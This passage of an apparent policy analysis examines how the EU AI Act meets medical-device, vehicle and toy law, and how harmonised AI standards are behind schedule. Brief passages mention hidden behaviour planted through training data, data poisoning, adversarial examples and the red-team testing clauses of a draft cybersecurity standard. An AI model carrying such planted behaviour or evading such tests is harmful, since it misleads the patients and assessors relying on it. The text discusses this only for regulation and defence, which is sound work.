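The hospital is also in the best position to prevent the problem. Before installing the update, it could run both versions of System A on last month's patients and count how many would change category. The hospital would need enough notice and a test copy from the vendors, and it can demand both when it buys the systems.

### Models that the product maker did not train

Companies increasingly build products on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Suppose the scan reader's maker adds a feature that drafts a written report using a language model licensed from another company. The maker is still the provider of the whole product, but it has never seen the text the model was trained on.

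Several provisions give it access to information:

| Provision | What the scan reader's maker can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | Information on what the model can and cannot do, enough for the maker to meet its own duties | Does not apply to most open-source models; protects trade secrets |
| Article 25(4) | Information, technical access and help, under a written agreement | The supplier may have more bargaining power |
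| Article 25(2) | Documents, known failure modes and access for testing, if the maker turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one | Does not apply if the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk use |

In July 2026, legislators specified the help that Article 25(2) requires and made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. Article 25(4)'s requirement for a written agreement creates a problem for open-source models, because it exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require the developer of a model that anyone can download to have an agreement with every company that builds the model into a high-risk product. Article 53, by contrast, exempts most such developers from preparing information for those companies.

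It is also unclear how much of Article 10 applies to a bought-in model. On a strict reading, the scan reader's maker would have to show that the language model's training text, which may include much of the public internet, is suitable and has been examined for bias. No manufacturer could do that alone. On a looser reading, a manufacturer that only writes instructions for a finished model has not used training to develop its system. Article 10(6) would then limit its duty to the test data, and nobody would have to examine the training data for bias in medical reports. The Commission should settle this in its guidelines. It could require the manufacturer to ask the supplier what it knows about the data and to test more thoroughly where the answers fall short.

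### What an assessor can check

A notified body can check how the finished product behaves. For example, it could ask radiologists to compare 300 drafted reports with the scans and count invented or missing findings. If they found none, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a hospital that writes 50 reports a day would still get about one faulty draft every two days, so radiologists would have to keep reading the drafts critically.

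The notified body will find it much harder to check the language model itself. Its powers to examine training data and model parameters are of little use if the manufacturer has neither. It can refuse the certificate, but the AI Act gives it no way to obtain the supplier's files. Under Article 75(3), a market surveillance authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the Commission's AI Office for help. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority can therefore learn more about the model after a patient has been harmed than the notified body could before the first sale. It would be better if notified bodies could make such requests too, under the same confidentiality rules.

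The request is not available for products in Section B. If the shuttle used a general-purpose model to interpret unusual traffic scenes, the approval authority would have to rely on vehicle law and whatever the manufacturer had negotiated.

Carmakers could fairly object that they have always bought parts without knowing every detail of how suppliers make them. An assessor may well learn more from testing the finished product for its actual purpose than from a description of the billions of web pages used to train the model. But unlike a brake supplier, who delivers a part to an agreed specification, a language model's supplier has usually promised nothing about how the model will handle medical reports.

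Good test results can also mislead. A language model may have been trained on published scans and reports that the manufacturer later uses as test cases, and it would then score better in the test than in a hospital. The manufacturer can avoid this without the supplier's help by using unpublished scans taken after the supplier finished training. Such a test would still not rule out hidden behaviour that someone planted through the training data.

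Suppliers also replace their models. In another of CERRE's cases, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model in a recruitment system with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. The same could happen to the scan reader overnight if its report feature calls a model on the supplier's servers. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the supplier might become responsible for a medical device. But a court would more likely hold the manufacturer responsible for choosing a component that could change without its consent.

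In its written agreement with the supplier, the manufacturer can fix the model version and require several months' notice before the supplier withdraws it. But certificates can last up to five years, and a supplier may not want to run an old model for that long. The manufacturer should therefore plan for at least one replacement model in its first assessment and keep enough unused scans to test it.

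### General assistants with no assessed purpose

Staff may also use a general-purpose assistant for high-risk work without anyone having assessed that use. CERRE describes a company that licenses an assistant for all employees. Its personnel staff rank job applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether this gives the assistant a new, high-risk purpose and makes the company its provider. The same question arises for a bank whose loan officers paste account statements into an assistant.

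CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, and suppliers of AI assistants would benefit from a high threshold. CERRE's concern is still reasonable, because a bank cannot write a technical file for every question its staff type into an assistant.

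But a summary that leaves out an applicant's second income can lead to a refusal, just as a low score can. The bank could allow summaries for general correspondence, block them for loan decisions, and assess a separate tool for that purpose. The bank would then know which version its loan officers use and could test that version on old applications before anyone relies on it.

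## Harmonised standards: how they are meant to join the two sets of rules

Before the bank can test its tool on old applications, it has to choose a test method and decide how many errors it will accept. The AI Act leaves both choices open, as it does for the maker of the scan reader. Harmonised standards are supposed to narrow them.

### How an annex creates the presumption

A harmonised standard normally ends with an annex, usually labelled ZA, containing a table that matches provisions of the law to clauses of the standard. If a manufacturer follows those clauses, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding provisions. The presumption does not cover provisions missing from the table.

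The table has no legal effect until the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Before doing so, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the AI Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

A standard can have one such annex for each of several laws. The European edition of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, already has one for the MDR and another for the IVDR.

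For example, Article 17(1)(g) of the AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The table in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, matches this duty with clause 8.1 of the draft and adds the remark "Subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9".

If the maker of the scan reader follows clause 8.1, authorities presume that its quality system properly includes risk management. But if its risk analysis breaches Article 9, for example by ignoring a foreseeable risk of altered scans, the maker fails the condition and loses the presumption on this line. Even when the presumption holds, it does not cover Article 9 itself, which has no entry in the table. To show that it meets Article 9, the maker needs a standard on risk management or its own argument.

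Other lines give more or less than this one:

| Duty in the AI Act | Clause in the draft | Coverage | What authorities presume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(f), procedures for managing data | 8.5 | Full | The company has suitable procedures |
| Article 17(1)(g), risk management within the quality system | 8.1 | Conditional | The system includes it, if it complies with Article 9 |
| Article 11(1), technical documentation | 8.7.1 | First sentence only | The file exists before sale and stays up to date, but its contents may be inadequate |
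| Article 17(2), adapting the system to the company's size | None | Marked "Not covered" | Nothing |
| Article 10, the data themselves | None | Not in the table | Nothing |

The table comes from the October 2025 draft, and the published version may differ. Even the first row provides limited assurance, because a company can have excellent procedures for collecting scans and still end up with scans from only 20 patients under 40.

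A quality management standard may also be unable to create a presumption at all. Article 40(1) gives high-risk systems a presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III of the Act. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes its scope as Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17, in Section 3. On a strict reading, only the table's line on the first sentence of Article 11(1) creates a presumption.

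Legislators seem to have assumed otherwise, because in July 2026 they added a reference in Article 40(2) to a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in both sections, though they left Article 40(1) unchanged. The manufacturer loses little by following the standard, because a well-run quality system is good evidence even without a presumption.

### The programme at the end of 2026

A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the AI standards for CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards organisations. A Luxembourg government fact sheet, Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development. Most of the published documents, such as one that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, create no presumption of conformity.

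The table lists the main standards meant to support the high-risk rules, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Standard | Purpose | Article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adopted 12 July 2026; in the Official Journal since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Finding, reducing and accepting risks | 9 | Public comment on the May 2026 draft |
| prEN 18282 | Protection against attacks specific to AI | 15 | Public comment since May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
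| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Measuring and managing bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public comment since May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Presumably human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |
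| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Separate project since August 2026 |

The dates for the quality management standard come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act and says it is not specific to any sector. It is a new European text, which Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, therefore cannot use that certificate to claim the presumption of conformity. The two standards overlap, and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes a table of corresponding clauses.

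Comment periods for the risk management draft varied by country. The period ran from 7 May to 30 June in Greece, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and from 11 September to 11 November in Germany, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before opening it to public comment. Sending it to the Commission first took extra time, but it may prevent the Commission from rejecting the finished standard.

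The committee originally planned two parts for the "trustworthiness" series, one on logging, transparency and oversight, and one on accuracy and robustness. It has since divided them into smaller parts, but some documents still reflect the original plan. The page for Part 2 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although its summary is about transparency. The risk management draft cites Part 1 as a binding reference on logging, transparency and human oversight, but Part 1 now covers only logging. Unless JTC 21 corrects the reference, a manufacturer who follows it will find nothing on oversight.

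### Why the standards are late, and what speeding up costs

The cybersecurity draft was due to go out for comment by 27 August 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, but did not go out until 7 May 2026. The logging draft reached the same stage more than 15 months late, according to the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays by allowing AI standards to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. National standards bodies normally vote twice on a standard, first during the enquiry, when the public can also comment, and then in a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the change as exceptional and temporary, and says the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

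If the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 deals with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A doctor might point out during the enquiry that a proposed test leaves out patients with implants. Manufacturers could then spend two years designing products to the first version while the committee corrects a fault it already knows about. This is probably better than no standard, since a manufacturer without one has to devise its own test and might leave out the same patients. But the Commission should look at unresolved comments when it reviews a standard, and exclude a clause from the presumption of conformity if a serious comment on that clause is unresolved.

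The quality management standard took 94 days to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the others take as long after publication, the cybersecurity standard could create a presumption of conformity from mid-April 2027 and the logging standard from 1 September 2027. The September date is three months before the requirements for credit scoring apply, and the bank should already have finished most of its tests by then.

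Completion dates for the accuracy and robustness standards are harder to predict. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. That is almost exactly two years before the requirements apply to products. At the Commission's average of six years per standard, both would be ready in 2032. They should take much less time, because JTC 21 had already worked on both subjects in the earlier two-part plan.

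According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission's original omnibus proposal would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for these dates, but the requirements will apply even if the robustness standard does not exist by then.

### Tests, limits or only a process

The drafts so far set out how a provider should organise its work and, for cybersecurity, what kinds of test it should run. They seem to let the provider set the pass mark.

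CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) comes closest to requiring the attack test that sectoral law lacks. Its clauses on adversarial testing cover choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover poisoned data, attacks on confidentiality and "red-team" tests, in which testers combine methods as a real attacker might. A clause on the product's life cycle covers events that trigger testing, so an update may require a new attack test.

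Assumptions about the attacker can change the result considerably. Suppose the scan reader's robust accuracy is 61 per cent when testers know every parameter of its model. Testers who can only submit scans and look at the marks might find harmful alterations for fewer scans, and so measure 80 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a hospital comparing two products needs figures produced under the same assumption. If the final standard lets each provider choose the assumption, it should at least require the provider to report it beside the result.

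The draft has a clause on acceptance criteria, and its scope includes "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But that clause shares a page with the clauses on two kinds of test and the start of the next chapter, so it has little room for numerical limits for products as different as tumour detectors and credit models. The introduction also lets providers use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify this in the technical documentation.

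The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which hardly describes a stop sign covered in stickers. Its broader term, "model evasion", would include the sign. However, cybersecurity concerns "malicious third parties", so the draft does little to settle whether the Act covers a radiographer who alters a scan using a valid login.

StandICT.eu's entry for the accuracy standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a maximum miss rate for tumours. JTC 21 is preparing more detailed evaluation methods for computer vision and language processing, which could ensure that two makers of scan readers calculate accuracy the same way. But the quality management draft states that not all harmonised standards have an Annex ZA, and a test method without one creates no presumption of conformity.

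No single error rate suits both a tumour detector and a tool that ranks job applicants, which is a good reason to leave limits out of general AI standards. A sectoral standard could set a limit, as UN vehicle rules do when they specify which cut-ins an automated car must handle without crashing. Until someone writes such limits for AI in medical devices, a manufacturer that follows every AI standard will still not know whether missing 8 per cent of tumours is acceptable.

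### Harm and acceptable risk in three standards

Medical device makers already manage risk under ISO 14971, and machine builders under ISO 12100. BSI's catalogue entry for the original proposal of the AI standard, prEN 18228, describes it as a way to "complement or extend" existing practice. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), uses the same basic method as the two ISO standards. All three combine the probability of harm with its severity, and put safer design before protective measures and warnings. They differ on what counts as harm and when a risk is acceptable.

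| | ISO 14971, medical devices | ISO 12100 (2010 edition), machines | prEN 18228, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or damage to health | Included | Included | Included |
| Damage to property or the environment | Included | Excluded | Included only if it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Interference with fundamental rights | Not included as such | Not included as such | Included |
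| When a risk is acceptable | When it meets criteria the manufacturer set; a medical benefit can outweigh a risk that does not | When the reduction meets at least the legal requirements, given the state of the art | When it meets criteria the provider set, including criteria for fundamental rights |

The draft closely resembles ISO 14971. Both require the company to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, and neither specifies acceptable levels. JTC 21 also took its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971. The maker of the scan reader can therefore keep the structure of its file and add infringements of rights to the list of possible harms.

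Machine builders have more to change. Under ISO 12100, a builder reduces a hazard, judges whether the result is adequate and repeats the process if it is not. The builder does not have to set a numerical limit first, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires thresholds to be set before testing. If a machine's needless stops cost a wheelchair user wages, ISO 12100 does not count that loss as harm, because nobody is hurt. Builders will face these differences once the Commission writes AI requirements into machinery law.

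Most of the differences only add work, because a company can meet the wider definition and the stricter limit. A real conflict can arise when reducing one kind of harm increases another. Suppose the maker of the scan reader has to choose between two versions, and 1,000 patients with tumours pass through the software each year:

| | Missed, aged 40 or over (900 patients) | Missed, under 40 (100 patients) | Total missed |
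|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 27 (3%) | 3 (3%) | 30 |
| Version B | 9 (1%) | 12 (12%) | 21 |

Version B misses nine fewer tumours. Under ISO 14971, the maker could choose it and argue that the benefit to patients as a whole outweighs the remaining risk. But with version B, younger patients are 12 times as likely as older ones to have a tumour missed. Version B would fail if the maker had set a criterion under the AI draft that no group's miss rate may be more than double another's. Neither standard determines whether missing nine fewer tumours justifies that inequality.

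The maker might avoid the choice by using version A for younger patients and version B for everyone else, which would miss only 12 tumours. It would find this solution only if it calculated the figures for each group, and it might not have done so if it had followed ISO 14971 alone.

Smaller disagreements can arise over property damage. If a surgical robot damages an operating table without endangering anyone, ISO 14971 counts the damage as harm. The AI draft apparently does not, though this is arguable because the EU Charter protects property as a fundamental right.

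Quality management is easier to combine. The draft of EN 18286 names ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers, and recommends adding the AI requirements to existing processes. It has tables matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality standard, but none for ISO 13485. Device makers therefore have to do that comparison themselves, and thousands may repeat the same work.

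### Standards written for both laws

The new passage in Article 40(2) is meant to reduce such repetition. It requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the sectoral laws in Annex I together. Before July 2026, the Act only required AI standards to be consistent with sectoral ones, and two consistent standards can still require different tests.

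A joint standard for scan-reading software could specify how many patients from each age group a study needs, how to calculate the miss rate and which alterations to try. With an annex for each law, one study could count as evidence under both laws. The standard could also settle the choice between versions A and B by specifying how large a gap between groups a medical benefit can justify.

The European Union left the Commission plenty of room, however:

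- The request must include harmonised standards only "as appropriate". Technical reports or guides would also satisfy the duty, but they create no presumption.
- The article sets no date for the finished documents.
- According to the preamble, the joint documents should build on harmonised standards already in the Official Journal. For the AI Act, the only such standard covers quality management.

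This order of work makes sense technically, since nobody can combine a device standard with an AI risk standard that is still changing. But it means the joint standards will probably miss the deadlines they were supposed to help with. Even if a joint standard took only the four years the Commission is aiming for, one begun in January 2027 would be ready in January 2031, well over two years after the requirements start to apply to medical devices. JTC 21 could help sooner by publishing a table that compares EN 18286 with ISO 13485, since the table would require no new tests or limits.

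The duty covers all of Annex I, including Section B, so the Commission must also consider machines, cars and aircraft. Most of those products do not yet have AI requirements that a joint standard could support.

### When a manufacturer can assess its own product

Standards also determine whether the makers of some products, including certain toys, need a notified body. Suppose a company makes a toy robot with AI that stops its arms when a child's fingers are in the way. The company can assess the robot without a notified body only if it applies harmonised standards for toy safety and, under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, standards or common specifications "covering all requirements" in Section 2.

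The toy maker cannot assess the robot itself if even one of the required standards is missing from the Official Journal. If every standard except the one on robustness were listed there on 2 August 2028, it would need a notified body, even if it had measured robustness more thoroughly than any standard would require. If the Commission withdrew a reference once all the references were published, the toy maker would again need a notified body.

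EN 18286 is the only AI standard a company can already use. It hardly helps with the option for which standards matter most, because it covers quality management, which is not in Section 2.

Read literally, the word "all" could also keep the option closed to everyone, even after JTC 21 finishes its programme. Section 2 includes Article 11, on technical documentation. In the October 2025 draft, EN 18286 covers only that article's first sentence, and the accompanying overview lists no other standard for the rest. JTC 21 may have seen no need for one, because the law itself specifies what the documentation must contain. The Commission should clarify that "all requirements" means those that need a technical standard, or adopt a short common specification for documentation.

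Another sentence in the same paragraph of Article 43 appears to contradict the condition. Under it, manufacturers "are not required" to choose an outside assessment solely because their product includes high-risk AI as a safety component, if sectoral law does not require one. A more natural reading is that high-risk status does not by itself remove the option to avoid outside assessment, but the manufacturer must apply the standards to use that option. The toy maker could argue that the sentence protects its choice even without AI standards, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the condition with no effect.

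The condition is strict, but it can be justified. A company that assesses itself has no outside assessor to judge an unusual test method, and an agreed standard partly makes up for this. The drafts weaken this justification by letting the provider set the limits. A toy maker could follow every clause and still choose a lenient pass mark that nobody outside the company reviews before sale.

### Common specifications and guidelines

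Article 41 lets the Commission fill gaps in the harmonised standards by adopting common specifications for the high-risk requirements. It may do so if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations refused, missed the deadline, did not follow the request, or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no reference to a suitable standard in the Official Journal, and none expected within a reasonable period.

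The Commission would find it hard to justify a common specification on cybersecurity, because a standard is planned for January 2027. Robustness is a better candidate. If JTC 21 has no draft robustness standard by mid-2027, the Commission could adopt a specification for robustness alone and repeal it when the standard arrives. The toy maker could then combine the specification with the other standards and still self-assess.

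Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but are less voluntary, because a provider that does not follow one must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission has fewer engineers to draw on than the standards organisations, and a specification written in a hurry could require an outdated test. Like the standards, these fallback specifications have been late.

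Guidelines are easier to publish than harmonised standards but have less legal effect. The guidelines on merged procedures, due by 1 August 2027, cannot create a presumption of conformity or allow self-assessment. They could still clarify practical points, such as whether a device maker may weigh a medical benefit against unequal accuracy, or whether one risk file can contain separate criteria for injury and for rights.

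The guidelines are due one day before the delegated acts in which the Commission may limit some AI Act duties. If the Commission prepares the two separately, it could issue guidelines on how to combine duties that the acts reduce the next day.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Critics say companies have too much influence over European standards. Experts usually take part through national standards bodies, often at their employer's expense. A large software company can pay someone to attend meetings for years, but few patient groups can. Companies therefore help decide how much evidence they will have to produce.

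CEN and CENELEC can reply that consumers and workers take part as well. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ANEC expects the standard to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The ETUC, the European trade union confederation, follows the committee's work and explains it to its members in a newsletter. This is good evidence that other interests took part, but it does not show how often they changed the text. JTC 21 could answer the criticism better by publishing which comments it rejected and why.

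A deeper objection is that engineers should not decide questions of value, such as how much worse a product may work for a minority. prEN 18228 mostly leaves these questions to providers. It requires each provider to set its own criteria, makes management responsible for the policy on setting them, and includes an annex on fundamental rights. This allows for differences between products, but providers, unlike the standards committee, do not have to consult the public.

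The quality management draft recommends consulting people whom the system could harm, from the first stage of development, and suggests asking them to help define which risks are acceptable. But this recommendation is in an informative annex, and the presumption of conformity depends only on the binding clauses in the table, so the maker of the scan reader could skip the consultation and keep its presumption. Putting a basic duty to consult in a binding clause would change that, although small companies would need a cheap way to comply, such as a shared patient panel.

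Without common limits, two manufacturers of software that looks for tumours in scans could follow the same standards, yet one might accept missing 5 per cent of tumours and the other 10 per cent. That is a difference of 50 patients in every 1,000 with tumours, and both products would have the same CE mark. The AI Act requires the instructions to give the software's accuracy, so a hospital could compare the measured results. The Act does not clearly require the instructions to give the manufacturer's limit, so the hospital might not know how much worse a future version could become and still pass.
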